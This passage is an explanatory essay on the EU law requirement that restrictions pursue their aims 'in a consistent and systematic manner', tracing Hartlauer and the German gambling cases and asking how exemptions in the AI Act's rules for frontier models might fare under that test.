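# The EU consistency requirement and frontier AI rules with exemptions

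## How EU courts test a restriction, and what frontier AI rules leave out

The consistency requirement is a rule of European Union law on how governments may restrict economic activity. Governments usually justify such restrictions by citing a public interest, such as health or crime prevention. The EU courts accept a restriction as a suitable means to that end only if it pursues the end "in a consistent and systematic manner". A law can therefore fail if it burdens one business and spares another that does the same harm, because a court may conclude that the law does little for its declared purpose, even if the harm is real.

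The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, used this wording in 2003 in *Gambelli*, a case about Italian betting rules, and later applied it to health care. The best-known health care case is *Hartlauer* (2009), in which the court ruled against an Austrian licensing rule for dental clinics partly because the rule exempted comparable businesses.

Rules on the most capable AI models also have many exemptions, of which four kinds matter most. The EU's AI Act does not cover military systems. Models that anyone can download often carry lighter duties. Rules that apply once a product reaches the market may not cover models that a company uses only in-house. And many rules apply only above a threshold, set by the computing power used to build the model or the revenue of the company that developed it. A company bound by such a rule can ask why, if the danger is so serious,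 the rule does not cover these cases. Some of the gaps can be justified, and others only make the rule incomplete, which EU law tolerates.

### The steps of proportionality review

EU courts assess restrictions using a test called proportionality. Suppose a seaside town bans kiosks from selling drinks in glass bottles, and a brewer in another Member State who sells only in glass challenges the ban in court.

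The judge first asks whether the ban has a legitimate aim, such as keeping bathers from cutting their feet. Protecting the canning plant down the road would not qualify. The first step of the test is suitability, meaning whether the ban can contribute to its aim. Reducing the broken glass in the sand is enough, even if some injuries still happen. At the second step, necessity, the judge looks for a less restrictive measure that would work as well. A deposit on each bottle might, in which case the ban would fail. At the last step, proportionality in the strict sense, the judge weighs the gain for the bathers against the brewer's loss. The Court of Justice often skips this step or treats it as part of necessity.

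If the town exempts the restaurant on the same beach, which still sells the same bottles to take away, the aim remains as legitimate as before, and the exemption doesn't show that a deposit would have worked. But it casts doubt on whether the ban reduces broken glass at all, because bathers can walk twenty metres further and buy their bottles there. The consistency requirement is therefore part of the suitability test. On this point, Harbo (2017), in *The Criterion of “Consistent and Systematic Manner” in Free Movement Law*, quotes Advocate General Maduro, who wrote in *Blanco Pérez*, a case on Spanish pharmacy licences, that a law counts as appropriate only when it shows a genuine concern for its objective and pursues that objective consistently and systematically. (An Advocate General is a member of the Court who advises the judges before they rule.)

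The exemption alone does not decide the brewer's case. Lawyers call a ban under-inclusive when it leaves out some of the activity that poses the risk, and most laws are under-inclusive to some degree. Much depends on whether the restaurant is a fair comparator, meaning an exempt activity that affects the law's aim in the same way as the regulated one. It isn't if waiters serve the bottles at tables on a terrace and clear them afterwards. Much also depends on displacement, meaning how far sales move from the kiosks to the restaurant. If the restaurant sells six bottles a day, the ban is incomplete but still reduces the glass on the beach. If all the kiosks' customers move to the restaurant, the ban changes who sells the bottles but does little to reduce the glass.

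Harbo worries that proportionality leaves courts so much discretion that one could question whether it is a legal test at all, and he asks whether the "consistent and systematic" criterion has made it more formal. The criterion has an obvious attraction for judges. In the beach case, the judge could check whether the town has followed its own aim, and would at least not have to weigh cut feet against the brewery's interests.

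### Two routes to court

The brewer is challenging a local measure, but any Member State's law can be challenged in the same way. These challenges rely on the free movement rules, the parts of the EU Treaty that bar Member States from unjustified restrictions on cross-border goods, services, establishment (setting up a business in another Member State), workers and capital. A case usually starts in a national court, which can ask the Court of Justice what EU law requires before deciding the dispute itself. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also sue the Member State directly.

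A challenge to an EU law relies instead on the general principles of EU law, chiefly proportionality and equal treatment, and on the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects the freedom to conduct a business, among other things. There are two main ways to bring such a challenge. One is an action for annulment, which must be brought within about two months of the law's publication. Member States and EU institutions can bring one freely, but a company has to show that the legislation concerns it directly and individually, and few companies can. The other is a reference to the Court of Justice from a national court that doubts whether the law is valid, since only the Court of Justice can strike down an EU law.

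The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly case law digest February 2026* (2026) includes a recent case of each type. *Vilniaus tarptautinė mokykla* was a freedom of establishment case involving an international school in Lithuania. In the other case, WhatsApp asked the EU courts to annul a decision of the European Data Protection Board, an EU body.

A company that has received an individual decision under an EU law can also challenge that law indirectly, by contesting the decision and arguing in the same proceedings that the law is unlawful. Technius did this after the Commission designated its service a "very large online platform" under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026), the issues before the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, included the legality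 of the designation rule and equal treatment. An AI model developer that wanted to challenge a gap in the EU's rules would probably have to do the same, because the two-month deadline for challenging them directly has passed.

The Court developed the consistency requirement in cases about national laws, which it reviews more strictly than EU laws. According to *Proportionality in EU Law* (2013), it normally holds Member States to the least restrictive means. It reviews EU laws in most cases only for manifest disproportionality. If a Member State had its own frontier AI law, a court would also first have to decide whether the EU's rules already settle the matter and leave no room for national ones.

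### What the AI rules regulate

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The term has no fixed legal meaning in the EU. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, instead uses the category of *general-purpose AI model with systemic risk*. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and it falls into this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its developer has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. The developer can try to rebut this presumption, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold.

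An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are available for anyone to download, run and modify. *Internal deployment* is the use of a model only within the company that developed it, for instance to write code or help train the next model.

The Act bans some practices. It sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants or control medical devices, and transparency duties for chatbots and synthetic images. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models. Their providers must supply documentation and have a copyright policy, though open models are exempt from some of these duties. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

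Constantino and van der Linden surveyed the edges of this structure. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, count seven categories of excluded systems, among them national security, military use, research and open-source software, and conclude that the Act may have missed the chance of a coherent approach. Their complaint is about policy, and a court would need more than that. They also concede that one of the seven, transport, is hardly an exemption at all, because other EU legislation is to impose the corresponding requirements. (Internal deployment and size thresholds are not on their list. Those gaps come mostly from the way the Act defines what triggers its duties.)

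### The Act's aims and timetable

Whether a restriction is suitable depends on its aim, and the AI Act has several. Article 1 lists a better-functioning internal market, wider use of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, support for innovation, and strong protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy, the rule of law and the environment. Parliament and the Council restated these aims more briefly when they amended the Act in July 2026.

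Because this list of aims is broad, an exemption is harder to challenge. An exemption for small developers may look odd in a pure safety law, but it fits a law that is also meant to support innovation. A challenger would have to argue that the exempted activity defeats the protective aim so badly that the other aims cannot explain the exemption.

The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also shows how EU lawmakers defend partial rules. It added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. In the preamble, the lawmakers call these bans "closely tailored", list what they leave out, including unrealistic depictions and images made with the person's consent, and declare the bans proportionate in the terms the Charter uses for limits on rights. This is the right defence for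 necessity and balance, since each exemption lightens the burden. But narrowing a rule to pass those parts of the test can leave it open to challenge under the consistency requirement, unless what it leaves out really differs from what it bans, as images made with consent plainly do.

Elsewhere in the amendment, the lawmakers used another defence, equivalent protection. They moved machinery out of the AI Act's main regime for high-risk products, but required the Commission to write matching safety requirements into the separate machinery law by August 2028. A court that looks at EU law as a whole may therefore not see a gap, even though the AI Act appears to have one when read alone.

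The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It left the starting dates for general-purpose models alone. The main dates are now these:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
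| 2 August 2026 | General date of application; the Commission can enforce the duties for models |
| 2 December 2026 | The new bans on intimate and child abuse images; marking of synthetic content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk systems that the Act lists by use, such as recruitment |
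| 2 August 2028 | High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices |

A staggered timetable creates a series of temporary gaps. EU lawmakers have some freedom to regulate part of a field first and extend the rule later. Lawyers call this the step-by-step approach.

### Consistency under the precautionary principle

Much of the case for frontier AI rules rests on harms that have not happened yet. The EU's precautionary principle allows authorities to act on such risks before the science is settled. The European Commission (2000) set out its approach to the principle in a Communication, a policy document without the force of law. Under these guidelines, precautionary measures should be proportionate, non-discriminatory and consistent with similar measures already taken. Authorities should also weigh costs and benefits and revise the measures as evidence comes in. The Commission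 presented the guidelines partly as a guard against disguised protectionism.

Under the Communication's own definition of consistency, a new measure should be similar in scope and nature to those authorities have already taken in "equivalent areas" where the scientific data are complete. One would therefore compare a new rule on a poorly understood risk with existing rules on well-understood risks. This comparison is wider than the one in the beach case, where the judge compared the kiosk with an exempt restaurant selling the same bottles. For frontier AI, it might mean asking whether the duties are out of line with EU requirements for, say, medicines or aircraft. The complaint about an exempt rival is closer to what the Commission calls non-discrimination, the principle that comparable situations should not be treated differently without objective grounds.

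Precaution also makes suitability harder to check. Harbo remarks that the principle lets an assumption replace a fact, so a court can hardly tell whether a measure is suitable or necessary. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the EU's official summary of the Communication, adds that the burden of proof may in some cases shift to the producer, who must then prove the absence of danger. But uncertainty about the danger does not justify every exemption. Even if a court cannot say how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe, it may still be able to see that an exempt model has the same capabilities as a regulated one.

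### No AI ruling yet

As of early December 2026, no EU court appears to have applied the consistency requirement to an AI rule. The cases that have reached these courts are about other issues.

Several of the references on the AI Act come from Bulgaria. In *Yettel Bulgaria*, a dispute over automatically generated phone bills, the national court asked whether Article 86 of the Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain AI-based decisions, entitles a customer to know how the company calculated the bill. EUR-Lex's *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Sofiyski rayonen sad (Bulgaria)* (2025) contains the full questions. A second reference, C-245/25, also concerns Article 86. One of its questions, published on EU Law Radar, is whether an expert's check of the AI's result is a sufficient explanation. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, believed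 these two were the first cases at any EU court to invoke the Act's substantive provisions, and thought that neither could yet succeed on that basis. MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026) covers a reference on whether software that simulates road accidents is "high-risk". These questions all concern how to interpret the Act, and none of them challenges what it leaves out.

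The first generative AI case at the Court of Justice, *Like Company v Google*, is a copyright dispute. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) dealt with a chatbot that draws on press articles to answer users. The opinion does not bind the Court, as Pliauškaitė noted in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, a 3 December 2026 column for an association of privacy professionals.

The silence is unsurprising because the rules for general-purpose models became enforceable only on 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reports. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that by mid-October the rules were facing their first enforcement test, over incidents at AI laboratories. If a case of that kind ends in a fine, the company can challenge the fine before the EU courts and, like Technius, also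 challenge the rule behind it. Until a court decides such a challenge, predictions of how it would treat the gaps have to rest on cases about clinics, betting shops and pharmacies.

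## Austrian dental clinics: the Hartlauer judgment

The health care precedent that the European Court of Justice cited in *Hartlauer* was *Corporación Dermoestética SA v To Me Group Advertising Media* (2008), decided eight months earlier. In October 2005 a Spanish cosmetic surgery company hired an Italian agency to advertise its treatments on Canale 5, a national television channel, and paid €2,000 up front. The agency then told the company that Italian law let private clinics advertise on local television but, in effect, not on national channels. It offered local slots instead and kept the money, and the company sued.

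The judges accepted that a government may restrict such advertising to protect public health. They dealt with suitability in a single paragraph. Italy banned the advertisements on national channels but allowed them on local ones, and its government had "not attempted to justify" this inconsistency, so the judges concluded that the rules could not properly achieve their health aim. They did not discuss how many people watched local television, or whether a viewer needed less protection from a local advertisement than from a national one.

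Italy might have been able to answer both points. Local advertisements presumably reached fewer people. They were also still regulated, since they needed regional permission and a clinic could spend no more than 5% of its declared income on advertising. But the Italian government had concentrated on arguing that the case was inadmissible, partly because a 2006 law had since abolished advertising bans in the professions. *Corporación Dermoestética* is therefore good authority on what happens when nobody defends an exception, but a poor guide to how convincing a defence has to be.

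### The refusals in Vienna and Wels

Hartlauer, a company based in Germany, wanted to open outpatient dental clinics in Vienna's 21st District and in Wels, Upper Austria. Austrian law classed such clinics as "health institutions", which needed the provincial government's authorisation to open. The province had to refuse if there was no "need" for the clinic, given the care already available from dentists and institutions under contract to the public health insurers.

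Vienna refused Hartlauer's application in August 2001. Its medical expert had counted 2,207 inhabitants per dental practitioner and considered this adequate, and the province concluded that another clinic would not substantially improve care. Upper Austria refused in September 2006, after considering how long patients waited for an appointment. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof, Austria's supreme administrative court, had annulled its earlier refusal from 2002. Hartlauer challenged both decisions before the same court, which asked the European Court of Justice whether the need test was compatible with freedom of establishment. The Grand Chamber, the large panel that hears the most important cases, answered in *Hartlauer Handelsgesellschaft mbH v Wiener Landesregierung and Oberösterreichische Landesregierung* (2009).

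Austria first argued that the case fell outside EU law because Hartlauer was the subsidiary of an Austrian company, which had set it up in Germany only to create a cross-border link. The judges did not pursue this argument because it was not obvious that the Austrian court's question was irrelevant or hypothetical.

On the substance, Austria relied on two aims. One was to maintain a balanced, high-quality service open to all. Austria gave priority to contracted dentists, who treat patients without charging them directly, and feared that new clinics would drive these dentists out. As Bot (2008) sets out the argument in *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Bot delivered on 9 September 2008*, private clinics would concentrate on the profitable treatments, while contracted dentists had to offer the unprofitable ones too. Some contracted dentists might then close their practices or leave the countryside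 for the cities.

The other aim was to protect the finances of the social security system. Hartlauer did not want a contract with the insurers, so its patients would pay the clinic and then claim money back, generally up to 80% of what the insurer would have paid a contracted dentist. The insurers therefore could not have avoided paying by refusing the clinic a contract. Austria also argued that supply creates its own demand in health care, so extra dentists carry out more treatments at the same price instead of bringing prices down or sharing out the existing work.

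The judges accepted both aims. They also accepted that a Member State may plan outpatient care and may need an authorisation scheme to fill gaps in remote areas and avoid duplication elsewhere. A need test was therefore not unlawful in itself. This fitted the Court's general caution about health systems. Hancher and Sauter (2009), in *One foot in the grave or one step beyond?*, reviewed its case law on the right to set up health care businesses and found that the Court had mostly upheld national rules. The main exception was rules so incoherent that they failed the proportionality test.

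Austria's rule had a weakness of this kind, because dentists could also form a group practice without any authority examining whether one was needed.

### Comparing clinics with group practices

The reasoning on consistency takes up nine short paragraphs, 55 to 63. The judges first restated the consistency requirement, citing *Corporación Dermoestética* and *Placanica*, a gambling case. They then noted that, whatever their size, new clinics had to pass the need test and new group practices did not.

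The Court then asked whether group practices could fairly be compared with dental clinics. Their premises and equipment could be similar, and in many cases patients would not notice the difference. Group practices generally offered the same treatments as clinics under the same market conditions, and could have as many practitioners.

The one clear legal difference was that dentists in a group practice were partners, personally liable and entitled to practise independently, whereas those in a clinic were employees. The judges gave this no weight, because nothing in the file showed that it had "any definite effect on the nature or volume of the services provided". Austria wanted to protect contracted dentists from competition and insurers from extra bills, both of which depend on how many patients a business treats rather than on who owns it. In a law on professional liability, the difference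 between a partner and an employee might have been decisive.

In paragraph 60, the Court reasons that if clinics and group practices can be equally large and provide the same volume of care, they can have a similar effect on the market. A group practice could therefore do the same damage that Austria feared from Hartlauer, to contracted dentists in the area and, through them, to the province's planning.

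On the financial aim, the judges assumed in Austria's favour that uncontrolled growth in clinics could raise insurers' costs. But the government had not explained why clinics would have this effect and group practices would not. The judges added that clinics might save public money, since several practitioners share the equipment and can treat patients more cheaply than a dentist working alone. This point adds little to the consistency argument, because group practices can share equipment too. It is more relevant to whether clinics were a financial threat at all.

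Austria had tried to explain why group practices and clinics were different. According to Advocate General Bot, it denied any "covert discrimination" at the hearing and said that group practices faced tight limits on their organisation, staff, equipment and premises. They could not employ other dentists, for example. But the Austrian court had written in its reference that a group practice's premises and equipment could be similar to a clinic's. Bot found the information contradictory. He thought the two probably competed in the same market, although clinics might perform more demanding operations, and he recommended leaving the question to the Austrian court.

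The judges decided the question themselves, relying largely on the Austrian court's description. Bot had seen an open question of fact, but on much the same evidence the judges found an inconsistency that Austria had failed to explain. In practice, the uncertainty counted against the government.

### The second ground: too much official discretion

Paragraphs 64 to 70 concern a different defect. Authorities that require businesses to get permission before exercising a fundamental freedom must apply objective, non-discriminatory criteria that applicants can know in advance, so that officials cannot decide as they like.

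Austrian law set need as the only condition, and the provinces measured it differently. Vienna counted patients per dentist but had never fixed or announced the number at which a need would arise, so Hartlauer could not tell beforehand whether 2,207 patients per dentist would count for or against it. Upper Austria worked out waiting times by asking dentists in the area, who stood to lose patients if the clinic opened. The judges disagreed with Bot, who had seen no problem because the law was public and listed the factors, the authorities had given reasons, and Hartlauer could go to court.

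Austria could have fixed either defect without fixing the other. Vienna could have made its test predictable by announcing that a need arose above, say, 2,500 inhabitants per dentist, but group practices would still have been exempt. Applying Upper Austria's test to group practices as well would have made the rule consistent, but rival dentists would still have supplied the evidence.

The final ruling doesn't settle whether the exemption alone defeated the law, because the Court objected to a need test where the law both exempts group practices and fails to limit official discretion. The reasoning suggests that the exemption would have been enough. The judges said that a law is suitable "only if" it is consistent, and then found that this one was not. In *Corporación Dermoestética* they had needed no second ground. Still, *Hartlauer* is slightly weaker authority than people sometimes assume,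 since the Court never had to decide whether the same exemption would defeat a need test that did limit official discretion.

### What the judges did not measure

The judgment contains no figures for the number of group practices, of patients they treated, or of dentists who had chosen that form to avoid the need test. The judges wrote that group practices "may" have comparable features and are "liable" to affect the market equally. They treated the possibility of displacement as enough and did not look for evidence that it had happened.

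By 2010, almost no dentists were using the exemption for group practices that had helped to defeat the law. Such practices had been possible since 2001, according to a court headnote on JUSLINE, an Austrian legal database. Yet on 1 June 2010, only 4 of the 3,779 dentists with their own surgeries were in one, or about 0.1%, according to the government's explanatory notes to the later reform (Austrian Parliament, *779 der Beilagen XXIV. GP*). Elsewhere the notes treat the 4 as the number of practices, but the share of dentists would still be very small. By comparison, Austria had 755 outpatient clinics of all kinds, dental and other.

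If the judges had required proof of actual displacement, these numbers would have given Austria a strong defence. They also lend some support to what Austria said at the hearing, since a business form that hardly any dentist chooses may not be a realistic substitute for a clinic. But there are other explanations for the low number. The notes attribute it to dentists' lack of interest in working together, and that could change.

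The judges also passed over a much larger exemption, for dentists who set up alone. These dentists did not have to show a need either, and they made up nearly all of Austria's established dentists. Together they must have accounted for far more of the insurers' bills than the few dentists in group practices. Yet the judges compared clinics only with group practices, the exempt businesses most like them. A group practice can add as much to the supply in a district as a clinic, while one more solo dentist adds little. On this reading, the judges cared more about how closely an exempt business resembled a regulated one than about the total size of the exemption.

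Because the Court had found the law unsuitable, it had no reason to consider necessity, meaning whether a milder measure would have worked. It also left unanswered the Austrian court's second question, which was whether provinces could also count the care that hospital outpatient departments provide when assessing need. The Court did not tell Austria how to repair the law. Austria could end the inconsistency either by subjecting group practices to the need test or by exempting the clinics from it.

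### Austria extends the test

Because EU law takes precedence over national law, applicants from other Member States could open clinics without a need test after the judgment, but applicants whose case had no link to another Member State still had to pass it. The government thought the reasoning also applied to outpatient clinics outside dentistry. It said a new law was urgently needed to stop foreign clinics from driving up the insurers' costs and to end the discrimination against Austrians.

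Austria chose to extend the test to group practices. The Austrian medical association wanted doctors to be able to form limited companies without any control on market entry. The government replied, in the notes published by the Austrian Parliament, that it would then have to give comparable clinics the same freedom, which would endanger the insurers' finances. Since 19 August 2010 group practices have needed approval under much the same criteria as clinics, and they may now be limited companies.

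The government expected about one new dental company a year, compared with 35 new group practices among other doctors. By regulating these few dental companies, Austria could keep its need test for every clinic. If an AI developer challenged a frontier rule because of its gaps, the legislature might likewise close the gaps and leave the developer's duties unchanged.

Austria also rewrote the test to deal with the second ground. Provincial authorities must now ask whether the applicant would substantially improve care in its catchment area, taking into account the population, transport links, the workload of existing providers and developments in medicine. They must also obtain a report from a planning institute, so they no longer depend on a survey of the applicant's competitors. The law still contains no fixed ratio of patients to dentists. The province of Styria drafted a regulation with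 its own objective criteria.

The new system also has exemptions, but they follow its aims more closely than the old exemption, which depended on whether the dentists were partners or employees. A clinic is now exempt from the need test if it provides only treatment that public insurance does not reimburse, because it costs the insurers nothing however many patients it attracts. The government gave IVF and cosmetic surgery as examples of such treatment. Doctors who already hold contracts with the insurers can form a group more easily, because the insurers and the medical associations have already planned their number. The government added that comparable clinics must have the same advantage.

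Austria's constitutional court, the Verfassungsgerichtshof, later reviewed the old test. In *TE Vfgh Erkenntnis 2011/10/6 G41/10 ua* (2011), it ruled that the test had not been unconstitutional, even though after *Hartlauer* it disadvantaged purely domestic applicants. The court held that the public interest in orderly hospital planning temporarily justified this disadvantage. During the proceedings, the Styrian medical association defended the original distinction, arguing that clinics have competitive advantages over group practices, so their uncontrolled growth could have a far greater impact. The Court of Justice had found this kind of explanation missing, but the association would still have needed evidence for it.

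The Austrian courts assessed the reformed test themselves, and this account includes no later Court of Justice ruling on it. According to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *RS Vwgh 2019/4/4 Ra 2016/11/0142* (2019), the constitutional court held that the need test for group practices had removed the reason for not applying the clinics' test in cross-border cases. Applicants could therefore no longer rely on *Hartlauer* to avoid the clinics' test. A decision on JUSLINE shows that the authority in Vienna had still relied on *Hartlauer* in June 2011 to approve a new dental clinic. The administrative court annulled the permit.

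## Gambling: partial bans and state monopolies

The judges in *Hartlauer* took their consistency test from gambling law, where governments often run the business they forbid to others. A state lottery limits gambling by keeping rivals out, but its profits grow as people gamble more. The government may therefore say it is fighting addiction when it is protecting its income.

### Encouraging gambling while restricting it

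In *Gambelli* (2003), Italian agencies collected bets and forwarded them electronically to a British bookmaker that had no Italian licence. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) accepted that a country may restrict betting to protect consumers and to prevent fraud and reckless spending, but only if the restrictions limit betting consistently and systematically. Authorities that encourage people to gamble to raise public revenue cannot justify restrictions by a need to reduce opportunities for gambling. The court restated this point in *Markus Stoß* (2010) and noted that it holds even if the restrictions cover only betting, so promoting a lottery can undermine a restriction on bookmakers.

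The reasoning in *Gambelli* could be about sincerity, since a government that advertises gambling is probably not very worried about it. It could also be about results, since the advertising may create more gamblers than the restriction deters. The two readings lead to different conclusions when a government sincerely wants less gambling but goes about it badly. In the German cases of 2010, the Court put the point in terms of results.

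*Placanica* (2007), another Italian case, concerned a different aim, which was to keep criminals and fraudsters out of betting. For that purpose, more legal gambling can be a good thing. Players will leave illegal bookmakers only if the legal ones are a "reliable, but at the same time attractive, alternative", and the Court accepted that this might take a wide range of games, a certain amount of advertising and new ways of selling bets. This is the policy of *controlled expansion*. (It did not save Italy's prosecutions, because a government may not punish people for lacking a licence that it has unlawfully put out of their reach.)

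The same advertising campaign can count against a law meant to reduce addiction and in favour of one meant to reduce crime. A challenger therefore has to establish what a restriction is for before pointing to a contradiction. The government has an incentive to choose whichever aim best fits what it was already doing.

### The German betting monopoly

On 8 September 2010, the Grand Chamber gave two judgments on German gambling law. Germany's federal states, the Länder, had reserved sports betting and most lotteries for public operators. Private companies could get permission to run casinos and gaming machines or to take bets on horse races.

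*Stoß* joined six cases from Hesse and Baden-Württemberg. Local businesses took sports bets for bookmakers licensed in Austria, the United Kingdom, Malta or Gibraltar, and the authorities ordered them to stop within one or two weeks or pay €10,000. The other judgment, the CJEU's *Carmen Media Group Ltd v Land Schleswig-Holstein and Innenminister des Landes Schleswig-Holstein* (2010), concerned a Gibraltar bookmaker that wanted to offer sports bets online in Schleswig-Holstein.

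The Court held that a country may put one game under a monopoly and license private operators for another, because games differ in their stakes and prizes, in how many people play, in how fast and repetitive they are, and in whether players have to turn up in person. It therefore rejected the simple argument that the monopoly on sports bets could hardly be about addiction because private firms could run slot machines, which are more addictive. It cited *Schindler*, an older case in which it had found that bingo and football pools were not comparable to the large lotteries that the United Kingdom banned.

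Schleswig-Holstein argued that EU law does not require gambling rules to be consistent with each other overall, and that failings in one sector could not affect the legality of the rules in another. The Court agreed that judges should in principle examine each restriction separately. But they still have to decide whether the restriction can achieve its aim, and what a government does about other games may affect the answer.

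In this case, it did. The federal economics ministry had relaxed the rules on gaming machines from January 2006, even though the Länder's own explanatory report on their new gambling treaty indicated that these machines carried the highest risk of addiction. The CJEU recorded these changes:

| Rule on gaming machines | Before | From 1 January 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines allowed in a café | 2 | 3 |
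| Machines allowed in an arcade | 10 | 12 |
| Minimum floor space per machine in an arcade | 15 m² | 12 m² |
| Minimum length of a game | 12 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Maximum loss | €60 | €80 |

The shorter games alone raised the maximum a player could play in an hour from 300 to 720. The number of casinos, which are also riskier than sports betting, had grown from 66 in 2000 to 81 in 2006.

In *Stoß*, the Court said that a national court could conclude from three findings together that the monopoly no longer effectively served its aim of preventing addiction: the monopoly advertised its other games to raise revenue, private operators could offer some games, and the authorities were encouraging or tolerating growth in games more addictive than those under the monopoly. In *Carmen Media*, the Court allowed the same conclusion without the finding on advertising, so that finding is not essential.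 Since private licences are not inconsistent in themselves, the conclusion depends mainly on the growth of the more addictive games.

The Court did not ask the German judges to check whether anyone had switched from football bets to slot machines. The Länder had defended the monopoly as a way to combat gambling addiction in general. If public policy was making that wider problem worse, the monopoly could be found unsuitable even if it slightly reduced sports betting, and so prevented some addiction, while casinos multiplied. The Court still left the German courts some discretion, because it said only that they "may legitimately be led to consider" the monopoly unsuitable.

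Germany could not use its federal structure to excuse the contradiction either. The Länder regulated betting and the federal government regulated gaming machines, but they were jointly responsible for meeting Germany's obligations under EU law and had to coordinate as far as those obligations required.

### Looking at practice as well as the text

The Länder wrote the German gambling treaty of 2008 after the country's constitutional court ruled in March 2006 that Bavaria's betting monopoly was unconstitutional, because nothing in law or in practice ensured that it reduced addiction. They kept the monopoly, made preventing addiction their main aim and banned gambling on the internet. Carmen Media argued that the inconsistencies remained after the reform.

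The Court told national judges to look at how the authorities apply a restriction in practice. It also held that only a particularly high level of consumer protection can justify a monopoly. The law must therefore ensure that the monopoly holder pursues that protection by offering a range of games that the authorities have planned for the purpose and strictly control.

Advertising was the clearest test of this. The court in Stuttgart had described massive campaigns for lottery products, on posters and online, which stressed the social, cultural and sporting causes that the profits supported. The CJEU accepted that a monopoly meant to fight addiction may advertise, but only as much as is needed to draw players away from illegal games. The advertising may not trivialise gambling, use good causes to improve its image or tempt people with large jackpots. Money for good causes can be a welcome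 side effect of a restriction but not the real reason for it, and protecting tax revenue cannot justify a restriction.

These limits narrow the justification that *Placanica* had allowed. A government that claims to be channelling players away from illegal games has to show that the advertising fits this claim, and a national judge can check this by looking at the advertisements.

The judges also took into account what the authorities tolerated, including new casino games on the internet, but they treated illegal gambling differently. The Stuttgart court had asked whether the monopoly was pointless when foreign bookmakers could reach German players online. The judges answered that difficulty enforcing a rule against foreign websites does not make the rule unlawful. A gap is stronger evidence of a government's policy when the government created it or chose to ignore it than when lawbreakers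 forced it open. The hard cases are those where the authorities could enforce a rule but rarely do.

A government does not need to study whether a restriction is proportionate before adopting it, but it must give judges enough evidence to assess the restriction if someone challenges it. In *Stoß*, the Court said the German courts had misread an earlier case, *Lindman*, in thinking it might require a prior study.

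How a licensing system works in practice can also matter when players sue for refunds. The CJEU's press release *Advocate General Emiliou* (2026) sets out his advice on a dispute between a German consumer and the Maltese bookmaker Tipico. He thought that a bookmaker without a licence may have to refund its customers' stakes, but not if a defective licensing procedure kept it from getting one and the authorities had assured it that they would not enforce the requirement in the meantime. His argument is about fairness to the bookmaker more than consistency.

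### Exceptions for a channel, a year and one Land

*Carmen Media* also dealt with the treaty's ban on internet gambling. The judges held that such a ban could be suitable even though people could still buy many of the same games over the counter, because the internet adds risks of its own. Games are available at any hour, and players are alone and anonymous, with nobody there to notice if they play all night.

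As an exception to the ban, the Länder could let operators go on selling lottery tickets online for one year, mainly to help two businesses, with 140 and 151 employees, that worked almost entirely on the internet. The Court did not think this would produce "a result contrary to the objective pursued". The exception covered only lotteries, gave companies time to convert a business that had been legal, and was open to every lottery operator in that position. Customers could stake no more than €1,000 a month, and operators had to keep minors out.

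The AI Act gives general-purpose models already on the market a comparable transition. It lasts two years instead of one and has no interim safeguards like the German ones, but it has the same purpose of giving existing businesses time to adapt, and it ends on a fixed date.

*Digibet* (2014) concerned an exception limited by both territory and time. At the start of 2012, Schleswig-Holstein, unlike the other fifteen Länder, began to license online gambling, including casino games. After a change of government, it joined their stricter treaty in February 2013, but the licences it had already issued stayed valid for a transitional period. Digibet, a Gibraltar company that was already the bookmaker behind one of the Stuttgart businesses in *Stoß*, was defending a claim by a state lottery company in North Rhine-Westphalia. It argued that Germany could not treat online gambling as too dangerous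 to allow in North Rhine-Westphalia while licensing it in Schleswig-Holstein.

The Court disagreed. The EU Treaty protects a country's constitutional structure, including the division of powers among the German Länder. The duty to coordinate in *Carmen Media* had applied between a Land and the federal government, whereas this case concerned Länder with equal powers that had made different choices. Even if a more liberal Land could weaken the consistency of German law as a whole, this exception applied in only one Land for a limited time, so it did not seriously affect the suitability of the rules elsewhere. The referring court still had to check whether those rules were proportionate in other respects.

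The argument about size is easier to accept than the one about federalism. Schleswig-Holstein has fewer than 4% of Germany's people, so even a thriving market there would leave most of the country under the ban. But if the division of powers were enough by itself to justify the difference, half the Länder could license a game while the other half banned it as a danger to the public, even though people could easily gamble online across the border. The Court relied on both arguments, so *Digibet* is weak support for a large or permanent regional gap.

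Schleswig-Holstein's exception to Germany's total ban on online gambling may also have lasted longer than the judges expected. According to dpa-AFX's *Geld zurück für unerlaubtes Glücksspiel?* (2026), Germany lifted the ban only in July 2021, and Schleswig-Holstein had opened its market earlier.

### Online slot machines and the 2026 judgment

On 16 April 2026, the Court returned to that ban in *European Lotto and Betting*. A player in Germany had lost money between June 2019 and July 2021 on the websites of two companies with Maltese licences. According to the law firm ECIJA's *Case CJEU C-440/23 on cross* (2026), he first sued in Germany and then assigned his claim to a third party, which brought it before a court in Malta. The companies replied that the German ban was unlawful because it breached their freedom to provide services.

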